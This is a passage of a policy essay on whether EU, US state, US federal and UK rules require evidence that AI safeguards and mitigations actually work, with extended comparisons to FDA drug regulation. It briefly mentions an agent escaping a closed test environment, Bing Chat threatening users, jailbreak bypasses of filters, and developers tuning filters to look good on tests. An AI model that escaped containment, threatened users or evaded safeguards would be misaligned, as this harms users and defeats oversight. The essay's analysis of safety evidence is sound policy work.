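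The scheme requires the most evidence for the worst harms, where evidence is hardest to get because those harms are too rare to count. Testing more prompts doesn't solve this problem for the rarest failures. Kaur calculates that if the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure would not halve the odds that a system is unsafe. The bottom row therefore requires different kinds of evidence. A developer that can't provide them could still offer the model to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5, but good behaviour by those users would not be evidence that the safeguards are ready for everyone else.

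## Do current rules ask for effective mitigations or only for mitigations?

Of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, only the EU requires developers of the most capable AI models to show that their mitigations hold up under attack. Three US states require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The US federal government and the UK mostly rely on companies to cooperate. Nobody requires a controlled comparison of harm with and without a mitigation, though the EU's rules call for an estimate of the difference.

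| Regime | What a developer must show | To whom | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | That the remaining risk is acceptable and the mitigations resist attack | The EU's AI Office | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| California, New York and Illinois | That it has published a safety framework and follows it; Illinois adds audits | The public and state officials | Civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation in California |
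| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, though it may offer early access | Federal agencies | None under the order |
| United Kingdom | Nothing, though it may offer early access | The AI Security Institute | None |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model by attacking it, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

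A developer that installs a useless filter arguably hasn't mitigated anything. But Article 55 doesn't say how far the risk must fall or what would prove that it has. Congress left a similar gap in US drug law in 1962, when it required "adequate and well-controlled" studies without defining either term.

The EU filled much of its gap in July 2025 with a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have to show compliance another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

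The Code's Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaks and attempts to train the safeguards away. The developer must test whether its mitigations work as planned, whether attackers could get around them or switch them off, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The more its case for release depends on a mitigation, the more thoroughly it must test that mitigation.

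So the Code requires evidence that mitigations work. A developer with a filter meant to stop beginner hackers could not comply just by showing that the filter was running.

The Code also comes closer to harm reduction than any of the other regimes. A signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must explain why in a Model Report and state the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The report must also compare the risk after mitigations are in place with the risk from the model when testers have drawn out everything it can do. This is close to a comparison with and without safeguards, which most published tests lack.

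However, the Code lets the developer choose how to make the comparison. Its examples of suitable tests range from question sets to human uplift studies, which provide very different amounts of evidence about harm. Tests must be reproducible and have both internal validity (the result supports the developer's conclusion) and external validity (the result carries over to real use). These requirements are sensible but much less specific than the FDA's list of acceptable controls, and two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a given test meets them.

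The developer also decides how much risk is acceptable. The protected assistant in the earlier example added 0.05 attacks a year, so a developer with a limit of 0.1 additional attacks a year could release it, but one with a limit of 0.01 could not. The Code requires developers to define and justify their criteria but doesn't set a numerical limit.

A model also doesn't need approval from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, before it goes on sale. A signatory sends its Model Report by the time of release, though it can sometimes send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. In this respect, the EU's rules are weaker than the US drug law of 1938, which made companies wait 60 days so that the FDA could object.

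The EU has stronger powers after release. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine developers. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It would have to show that the developer had broken the Act, because breaking the Code isn't an offence in itself.

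Developers share most of the evidence only with the AI Office. Signatories need to publish a summary of a Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Secrecy protects details that would help attackers, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking whether the Office is accepting weak evidence.

Incident reports could show how mitigations perform in practice, but what gets reported depends on what counts as an incident. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the reporting duty in Article 55 depends on one definition, whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks the legal uncertainty may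 be part of the reason and argues for interpreting the duty in light of its purpose.

The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that escapes from a closed test environment but causes no harm might therefore fall outside the definition, even though the escape is strong evidence that the containment failed.

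### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, a policy for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack.

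SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model and using third parties to assess their "effectiveness". These terms seem to require effective mitigations, but the Act requires only the description. It doesn't specify how effective a mitigation must be or what kind of test would show it.

SB 53 turns the promises in a company's framework into legal duties, which makes them more credible but also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep them vague. Suppose one company promises to release a model only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 jailbreak attempts succeed, and another promises to apply "safeguards that we consider appropriate". If both release models with a jailbreak success rate of 2 in 1,000, only the first has broken the law. The second would probably still be complying at 200 in 1,000.

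By itself, SB 53 requires companies to show that they have published a plan and that their mitigations match it. Only companies whose own frameworks promise evidence that the mitigations work have to provide it.

A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. If a company found that its model could help people build a biological weapon, it would have to summarise that finding. Whether it would have to publish its filter's test scores seems to depend on whether its framework makes those tests part of the assessment.

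SB 53 improves on early drug law in one respect. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The maker of Banbar, the useless diabetes remedy, was saved by his sincerity, but under California's rule he would also have needed reasonable grounds for his claims. A developer that calls its safeguards highly effective without testing them properly could be liable even if it believes what it says. It could avoid that risk by making no claim about how well they work.

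*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence. Regulators may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the companies' claims about the risks and how effective their practices are.

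California's SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. The state's emergency services office receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, and the Act protects whistleblowers. But it gives the state no power to test a model before release. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and describe SB 53 as a first step that others should follow.

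The penalties are also small. Only the attorney general can seek them, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. A delay of a few days could cost a large developer more than that. Damage to the developer's reputation or a lawsuit that cites the broken promise might matter more than the penalty.

New York came closer to requiring mitigations that work. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A developer with weak safeguards could have broken the law even if it had followed its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December on the condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments removed the ban. According to *Comparison of California's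 SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026), the amendments brought the law closer to California's.

The removed language would have left a court or regulator to decide what risk was unreasonable, which might have taken years of litigation. But it would have made compliance depend on the safety of the model as well as on the company's paperwork. The final law requires published frameworks, transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. New York also created an oversight office to administer these requirements, which may give the state more capacity to examine what companies submit.

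In 2026, Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind. Its SB 315 closely mirrors the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center identifies audits as the main addition.

An audit of whether a company has followed its own framework can only be as demanding as the framework. For the company that promised a success rate below 1 in 1,000, the auditor would have to look at test results, and might find that the company had miscounted them. For the one that promised "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor could confirm little more than that someone had considered the question. Audits would still catch companies that don't do what they say, which outsiders currently have trouble detecting.

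Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to US securities law. A company selling shares has to disclose the risks, and investors then decide whether to buy. Illinois similarly requires disclosure, and on its face the law doesn't give the state power to decide which models are good or bad. The comparison is apt, but it also shows a weakness of relying on disclosure. An investor who ignores a company's disclosures mostly risks their own money. If a developer discloses that its safeguards against biological misuse are poor, the people most at risk never chose to use the model, and some customers may prefer it because it refuses less.

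The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Fixed technical rules would indeed age badly, since a law that named specific test prompts in 2025 would have been useless within months. But a legislature can require evidence that mitigations work without prescribing the test. Congress did this for drugs in 1962, and the 1970 rules on controlled studies have lasted more than fifty years partly because they never required one particular design.

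Other states may copy this approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks and includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among its examples. The GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that the three state laws together are moving US regulation towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act. The paperwork is comparable, since both systems rely on frameworks, model reports and incident reports, but the standards developers have to meet are less so. In Europe, a signatory has to justify its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable, while a developer in California has to show that it did what it said it would do.

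### The US federal government

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Models that score high enough become "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

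All of this is voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) shows that the order also provides for nondisclosure rules and has companies and the government choose the trusted partners together. These terms make participation more attractive to developers and make the public less likely to learn what the government found.

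The order also focuses on what a model can do. A benchmark of hacking ability can show that a model needs strong safeguards, but not how well its existing safeguards work. To find that out, agencies would have to test each model with its filters on and with them off.

The government has not published the testing framework that followed, so outsiders can't tell whether agencies do this. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order is about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure and leaves biological weapons largely to other policies.

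Ten days after signing the order, the government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Submitting evidence was voluntary, but the penalty for a safeguard that officials distrusted could be severe. The order had given Anthropic no standard to meet and no way to know in advance how serious a bypass had to be before the government would act. Even a stricter written requirement could have been easier for the company to plan for.

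Earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. They did not cover every leading developer or require anyone to publish test results. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing of some models before release.

### The United Kingdom

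The UK's AI Security Institute is among the best government testers and has found universal jailbreaks in many AI systems, but no law entitles it to test them, so it depends on companies for access. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee explained in *Guardrails for growth* that cooperation doesn't guarantee that the Institute will see a model before release or learn about incidents, or that anyone will act if the Institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

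The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. These include the lack of independent verification of safety claims, the absence of safety evidence before release, and the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models and to restrict or stop their deployment.

These gaps depend on one another. The government can't verify a claim about a filter if the company refuses access to the model, and a bad test result changes little if nobody can delay the release. The committee's first gap, the lack of a definition of acceptable harm or risk, may be the hardest to close. A tester can report that an expert needs seven hours to break a safeguard, but someone has to decide whether seven hours is enough. The committee says such decisions belong to the government, which is accountable to Parliament.

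It recommends that the government publish a strategy explaining how existing and new laws will fit together, and says that five approaches may be needed:

- specific laws and regulations for known risks
- a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are violated
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

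The proposed duty to prevent harm comes closest to requiring what safeguards are meant to do. But if it applied only after someone had been hurt, it would work much better for fraud than for pandemics, because a developer with poor safeguards could easily go years without causing a pandemic. For rare and severe harms, the duty would have to require developers to show in advance that their safeguards work, so the committee's gap on evidence before release matters.

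On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles for AI (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They are human control, transparency, directing AI towards good uses, and independent verification. For verification, experts, possibly working inside the companies, would check whether developers are managing risks effectively. The word "effectively" suggests that Burnham wants more than proof that mitigations exist, but the principles don't oblige companies to do anything.

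Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, asked how willing the companies were to accept this. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's publication about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken with leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some of them thought intervention was needed. Some redactions may be justified, but under a voluntary arrangement the company being evaluated has considerable influence over what others see.

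Less than a week later, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that most development takes place in the United States and China, so Britain could lose access to new technology if it passed such a law alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) also reports Reynolds's warning about losing the newest models.

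The concern is reasonable for a market of Britain's size, but it is a weaker argument against asking for evidence that companies already have to produce for someone else. A developer that has written a Model Report for the AI Office could easily send a copy to London, so a British law modelled on the EU's Code would give it less reason to withhold a model than a law with its own tests. Burnham's support for verification is compatible with Reynolds's opposition to a national law if the government hopes to secure verification through an international agreement. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and the committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use the role to bring about a convention.

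Britain may get some inspection powers sooner through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government proposed an amendment on October 19 to help it find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause more broadly, as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Much will depend on the forthcoming secondary legislation. A power to investigate could produce good evidence about why a safeguard failed, but it wouldn't require developers to have any evidence before release that their safeguards work.

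### What companies promise in their own frameworks

The state laws hold companies to their own frameworks, so it matters what those frameworks promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve frameworks with risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

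The benchmark was demanding, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 51%, so most could have improved a lot by copying their competitors.

The study describes what a strong commitment on mitigations would look like. A company picks a measurable sign of danger and sets a threshold for it. It then picks a measurable sign that its mitigations are working and sets the level they must reach if the danger threshold is crossed. For example, a company could commit that if its model doubles the share of beginners who can break into a practice network, its filter must bring that share back to within a tenth of its original level before release. If the filter can't do this, the company must stop. Anyone with the test results could then check whether the company had kept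 its commitment.

Few frameworks contain such thresholds. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the study that covers them, was 17%. A company that combined all the best practices would have scored 28% in this part, compared with 75% in governance. Companies can copy a risk committee or an audit procedure from a bank, but they can't learn from another industry how well a filter has to work against jailbreaks.

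Frameworks did slightly better on risk treatment, which covers the mitigations. The median score was 21%, and a framework combining the best practices would have scored 54%. Many companies promised to develop mitigations without specifying them in advance, and used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. For loss of control over a model, they mostly described research they hoped to do.

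Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company's practice can also be better or worse than its written policy. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5, for instance, included more than 1,000 hours of outside attacks. The study is therefore better evidence about what a regulator could enforce than about how safe the companies' models are. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

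The largest developers promise some evidence that their safeguards work. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with dangerous capabilities. Staff write a report on the safeguards, an internal advisory group reviews it, and the company's leaders make the decision. The framework matches types of claims to types of tests. For example, OpenAI might use expert and automated red-teaming to support a claim that malicious users can't get dangerous help from a model. The framework doesn't set a pass mark for these tests.

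Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in September 2025, the company may make a model that reaches a critical level of capability generally available only after the company's own governance body finds the model's safety case adequate. The safety case has to consider how likely misuse is and how bad it would be, so it is closer to an estimate of harm reduction than a jailbreak score is.

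Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under earlier versions, the company committed not to deploy a model past a certain capability threshold until its safeguards met a corresponding standard. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also introduced regular public reports on how the models' capabilities, the likely threats and the company's mitigations fit together, with an assessment of the overall risk. Outsiders may learn more about whether mitigations work from these reports than from the old policy, but the new policy may commit Anthropic to less if the mitigations don't work.

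Other frameworks also take competitors into account. Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promises to say so publicly and to remain more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

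SB 53 allows developers to revise their frameworks. A developer that makes a material change has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and must then follow the new version. Publication should make it easier to see when a company has weakened a commitment, which Stelling and colleagues found hard to distinguish from legitimate revision. But unlike a drug company, which can't redefine substantial evidence when its product fails a trial, an AI developer in California whose filter falls short of its own published standard can lower the standard, explain why, and then release the model.

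## Would an evidence requirement do more harm than good?

Since the early 1970s, critics of US drug law have argued that demanding proof of effectiveness hurts patients by keeping useful drugs from them. Opponents of AI regulation now make a similar argument about AI models. Its strength depends on what a law would demand, and a legislature could choose among at least four kinds of requirement:

- Reporting: the developer tests its safeguards and gives a regulator the results, but there is no pass mark.
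- Proof before reliance: the developer may use any safeguard, but it needs good evidence for each one that it cites as a reason why a release is safe.
- Proof before use: the developer may not install a safeguard until it has shown that the safeguard works.
- Model approval: the developer may not release a model until a regulator accepts that the model as a whole is safe.

### Fewer new drugs after 1962

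In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known estimate of the 1962 law's costs by comparing the number of new drugs reaching the US market before and after the law.

| Period | New chemical entities per year | Other new drugs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

A new chemical entity is a drug whose active ingredient nobody has sold before. The other new drugs were mostly copies or new combinations of existing drugs.

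New chemical entities fell from an average of 42 a year to 16. The drop could have been beneficial if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman also checked whether quality had risen. He reasoned that doctors eventually notice when a drug does nothing and stop prescribing it. If the law had kept out many useless drugs, sales of new drugs should have held up better after 1962 than before. He found little sign of this and concluded that consumers had lost far more than they had gained.

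The weak point in this argument is the assumption that doctors notice when a drug doesn't work. Thousands of doctors, by the maker's count, were still prescribing the antibiotic combination Panalba when the FDA moved to take it off the market as ineffective.

A before-and-after comparison also mixes the law's effect with everything else that changed. Wardell and Lasagna acknowledged in *Regulation and Drug Development*, a critical study from the 1970s, that the industry might already have solved the easier problems. (Lasagna also opposed weak evidence, and had criticised the quality of drug trials at the Senate hearings.) The table shows that copies and combinations were already declining before the law passed but new chemical entities were not, which makes it more likely that the law contributed to the fall in new chemical entities.

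The cost of developing a drug also rose. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts it at about $24 million in 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Wardell and Lasagna estimated more cautiously that costs had at least doubled since 1962, and they blamed the law for a substantial part of the increase.

### The drug lag

Wardell and Lasagna compared the United States with Britain, where companies faced looser rules. They examined 180 drugs that reached either market from 1962 to 1971. Of the 82 that became available in both countries, 43 reached Britain first, by an average of 2.8 years, and 25 reached the United States first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 reached both countries in the same year. The remaining 98 drugs were on sale in only one country at the end of 1971, 77 in Britain and 21 in the United States.

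Britain had drugs that the United States lacked for a total of 376 "drug-years", while the United States had drugs that Britain lacked for 127. This difference became known as the drug lag.

Delaying a good drug by a few years can be very costly. Wardell and Lasagna cite Peltzman's calculation for a hypothetical drug that would gradually cut deaths from heart disease by 10%. Delaying it by two years would have cost the country $2.5 billion in the dollars of the time.

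But counting drug-years treats every drug as equally valuable. Britain had a four-year lead with clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug. Wardell and Lasagna called this lead "a distinct medical advantage" if the drug did prevent vascular disease. A US trial had already failed to show a benefit for heart attack survivors. A large international trial later found more deaths among men taking clofibrate than among those taking a placebo, so those four years may have done British patients more harm than good.

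Wardell and Lasagna's best example is propranolol, a beta blocker. British doctors were using it for angina and high blood pressure while the FDA had approved it only for other conditions. The FDA approved it for angina in 1973 but had still not approved it for high blood pressure in 1975, despite evidence that Wardell and Lasagna considered unequivocal. This delay probably harmed patients. However, other beta blockers were delayed partly because large US trials of them stopped for a time over a suspicion that they caused tumours in mice. A law that required only proof of safety could have caused that delay too.

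Economists later used Britain as a control group to isolate the effect of the US law. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the two countries were otherwise similar, the law roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug, and factors common to both countries roughly tripled it.

So the law probably did make new drugs slower and more expensive to develop. It is much less clear whether patients lost more than they gained. Wardell and Lasagna wrote that people really need to know how patients fared under each system, and that few reliable data existed. The political scientist David Seidman wrote that the policy community gave the early cost-benefit studies an "exceedingly chilly" reception.

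### Should safety be enough?

Some critics want Congress to drop the effectiveness requirement for drugs. They argue that very sick patients can't wait for long trials, and that once a company has shown a drug to be reasonably safe, patients and doctors should be free to try it while researchers collect evidence of its benefits. The idea dates back to at least 1973, when California's delegation to the American Medical Association proposed seeking repeal of the 1962 amendments.

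*Experts warn against decoupling safety and effectiveness from FDA approval* (Craven, 2025) describes a reply to recent proposals of this kind, which Patricia Zettler and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argue that safety can't be judged separately from effectiveness, because no risk is acceptable if a drug does nothing. For example, the FDA approved thalidomide for leprosy and multiple myeloma because its benefits for those patients were worth the risk of birth defects. They also argue that drug development takes a long time mainly because it is hard to find out whether drugs work, which would still be true without the effectiveness requirement.

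A major objection to approving products on the promise of later evidence is that the evidence may never arrive. Patients who can buy a drug have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, and companies have little reason to run a trial that could end their sales. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of follow-up studies that companies had agreed to run for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments.

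Regulators can also act quickly while still requiring evidence that a product works. In 2020, companies tested COVID-19 vaccines in randomised trials with tens of thousands of people, and regulators authorised them within a year.

An AI developer can collect evidence after release more easily than a drug company can, since it can observe how people use the model and change a filter in hours. But it has the same incentive as a drug company to put off a test that might go badly, and evidence collected after release could come too late for a safeguard against pandemics.

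### "There will not be an FDA for AI"

On May 6, 2026, White House National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026) that the government might have AI models go through a process to be "proven safe" before release, like a drug. The White House chief of staff soon played this down. On May 21, President Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI, saying it "could have been a blocker".

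The order was much weaker than Hassett's remark suggested. According to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026), the draft gave the government access to some models 90 days before launch, but only if companies agreed, and it ruled out mandatory licensing. The version Trump signed in June cut this to at most 30 days. In July, the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said, "There will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). He objected to companies needing "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out".

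*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes the fullest case against approval in this dispute. It opens with estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year, though it dates the approval of propranolol for angina to 1978, five years later than Wardell and Lasagna do. It argues that officials tend to be too cautious because they get the blame when a drug they approved hurts someone, but hardly anyone blames them for the "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting for a drug. It adds that delaying an AI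 model could do even more damage, because people would use the model for everything from reading medical scans to finding software flaws.

The essay also compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays current. This comparison overstates how much time regulation adds, because the figure for drugs includes years of research, starting with the drug's discovery, that companies would need to do anyway. But the short life of AI models is a real problem. A six-month trial would take up about half of a model's useful life, while a 30-day test would take up less than a tenth.

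The objection that testing delays useful models is strong for ordinary harms but much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose a new model would be worth $2 billion a month more to society than the one it replaces, and testing its safeguards delays it by three months, at a cost of $6 billion. If the safeguards are meant to prevent a $1 trillion disaster, the test is worth the delay as long as it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points. If the worst likely outcome is $10 billion in fraud, the test would have to lower the chance by more than 60 points, which is hardly believable.

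The harm from delaying a model for testing depends partly on how soon other countries will have similar models. Görgen quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months. If he was right, a 30-day test would have taken up a sixth of the time available to prepare defences, and a year-long trial all of it.

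The essay's constitutional argument is also against requiring approval. The essay argues that AI models produce speech, so requiring permission to release one resembles censorship before publication. A duty to report test results would not stop anyone from publishing, although a company could still challenge it as forced speech.

### Where the drug model fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Because the regulator can refuse, companies have a strong reason to test properly.

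They argue that an evidence requirement works for drugs because several conditions are favourable. A drug is a specific molecule from a known company. Researchers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it happens. Trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals and outside scientists. Selling an unapproved drug on a large scale is also hard to hide.

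AI meets these conditions less well. Anyone who trains a model further or connects it to new tools may change its risks, so it is hard to say when the model has become a new product. Nobody has a full list of the harms AI could cause, let alone their probabilities. Testers tend to look for dangers they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

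Regulators also see little of what happens inside AI companies. US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing similar exists for AI developers. And holding back a model doesn't remove the danger the way shelving a failed drug usually does, because someone could steal the model.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. Training the most capable models takes so much computing power that regulators could probably detect it, and few companies can afford it. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. European countries long had weaker drug rules than the United States but then moved towards the American standard, contrary to the fear that countries always compete to have the loosest rules.

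The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that FDA-style rules suit specific applications better than general-purpose models, whose possible harms may be too many to list. But it presents the FDA's ability to make companies produce information as a lesson for AI in general.

These arguments are strong against approval of whole models but weaker against a requirement for evidence about mitigations, because the claim to be tested is narrower. Testing cannot establish whether a model will ever contribute to a catastrophe, but it can show whether fewer beginners break into practice networks when a filter is on.

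Even with the narrower question, test results go out of date, and someone still has to convert them into an estimate of harm prevented.

### When a demand for evidence delays action

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also warns that politicians and companies can use a demand for evidence to avoid regulation altogether. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, for example, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Other opponents of the bill pointed out that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

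*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that the available evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger, for instance, flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. The paper also notes that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research for decades to delay laws they opposed, though it acknowledges that people who ask for evidence-based AI policy are a varied group.

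It answers by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation restricts what companies may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation makes them produce or disclose information, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because the resulting information helps to improve that understanding.

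By this reasoning, a reporting requirement should not have to wait for proof that it will reduce harm. The argument is weaker for model approval, which would restrict what companies may sell.

Whether an evidence requirement does more harm than good depends mostly on who loses when the evidence is missing. Under the 1962 drug law, the company loses, because it may not sell the drug. In the debate over the California bill, the public lost, because missing evidence of harm became a reason not to regulate. The public would also lose if legislators said they couldn't require a safeguard against AI-assisted pandemics until someone proved that it prevented them, because nobody could run that trial.

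### Using a safeguard and relying on it

Requiring proof before a developer may use a safeguard would be a mistake for a similar reason. Suppose a developer has set its limit at 0.1 additional attacks a year, as in the earlier safety case, and tests show that its filter keeps the figure at 0.09. The developer has also built, but not yet tested, a monitor that might lower the figure to 0.05. If the law required proof before use, the developer would have to release the model without the monitor, and the public would lose whatever protection the monitor offered.

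If the law required proof only before a developer relied on a mitigation, the monitor could stay on, but it wouldn't count in the decision to release the model. Suppose the filter alone keeps the figure at only 0.15. The developer couldn't make up the difference by pointing to an untested monitor. It would have to test the monitor, improve the filter or limit who can use the model.

Drugs are different because an unproven drug may do direct harm or lead a patient to give up a better treatment. Most safeguards can run alongside others, but some do harm. A filter may block medical researchers, and a monitor that reports users to the police may report innocent ones. A sensible rule could follow the two stages of US drug law, which has required evidence of safety since 1938 and of effectiveness since 1962. The developer would check that a safeguard doesn't do serious harm before using it, and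 would have to show that it works before relying on it to justify a release.

Some developers might still drop useful safeguards under this rule, because an untested safeguard costs money to run and wouldn't help them get a model released. They might also avoid testing an optional safeguard for fear of having to report that it failed. A regulator could reduce that fear by not penalising developers for bad results on safeguards they don't rely on.

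It is harder to stop developers from optimising for the test. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a filter, all of which miss 5% of harmful requests, and tests each on the same 500 prompts. If the versions' errors are unrelated, luck alone will make the best one appear to miss only about 3.2%. A developer that reports only this version will seem to have cut failures by more than a third. Testing the chosen version on new prompts would bring the figure back to about 5%. This problem affects every kind of requirement, including reporting, because companies want good scores to show their customers.

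### Who should see the results?

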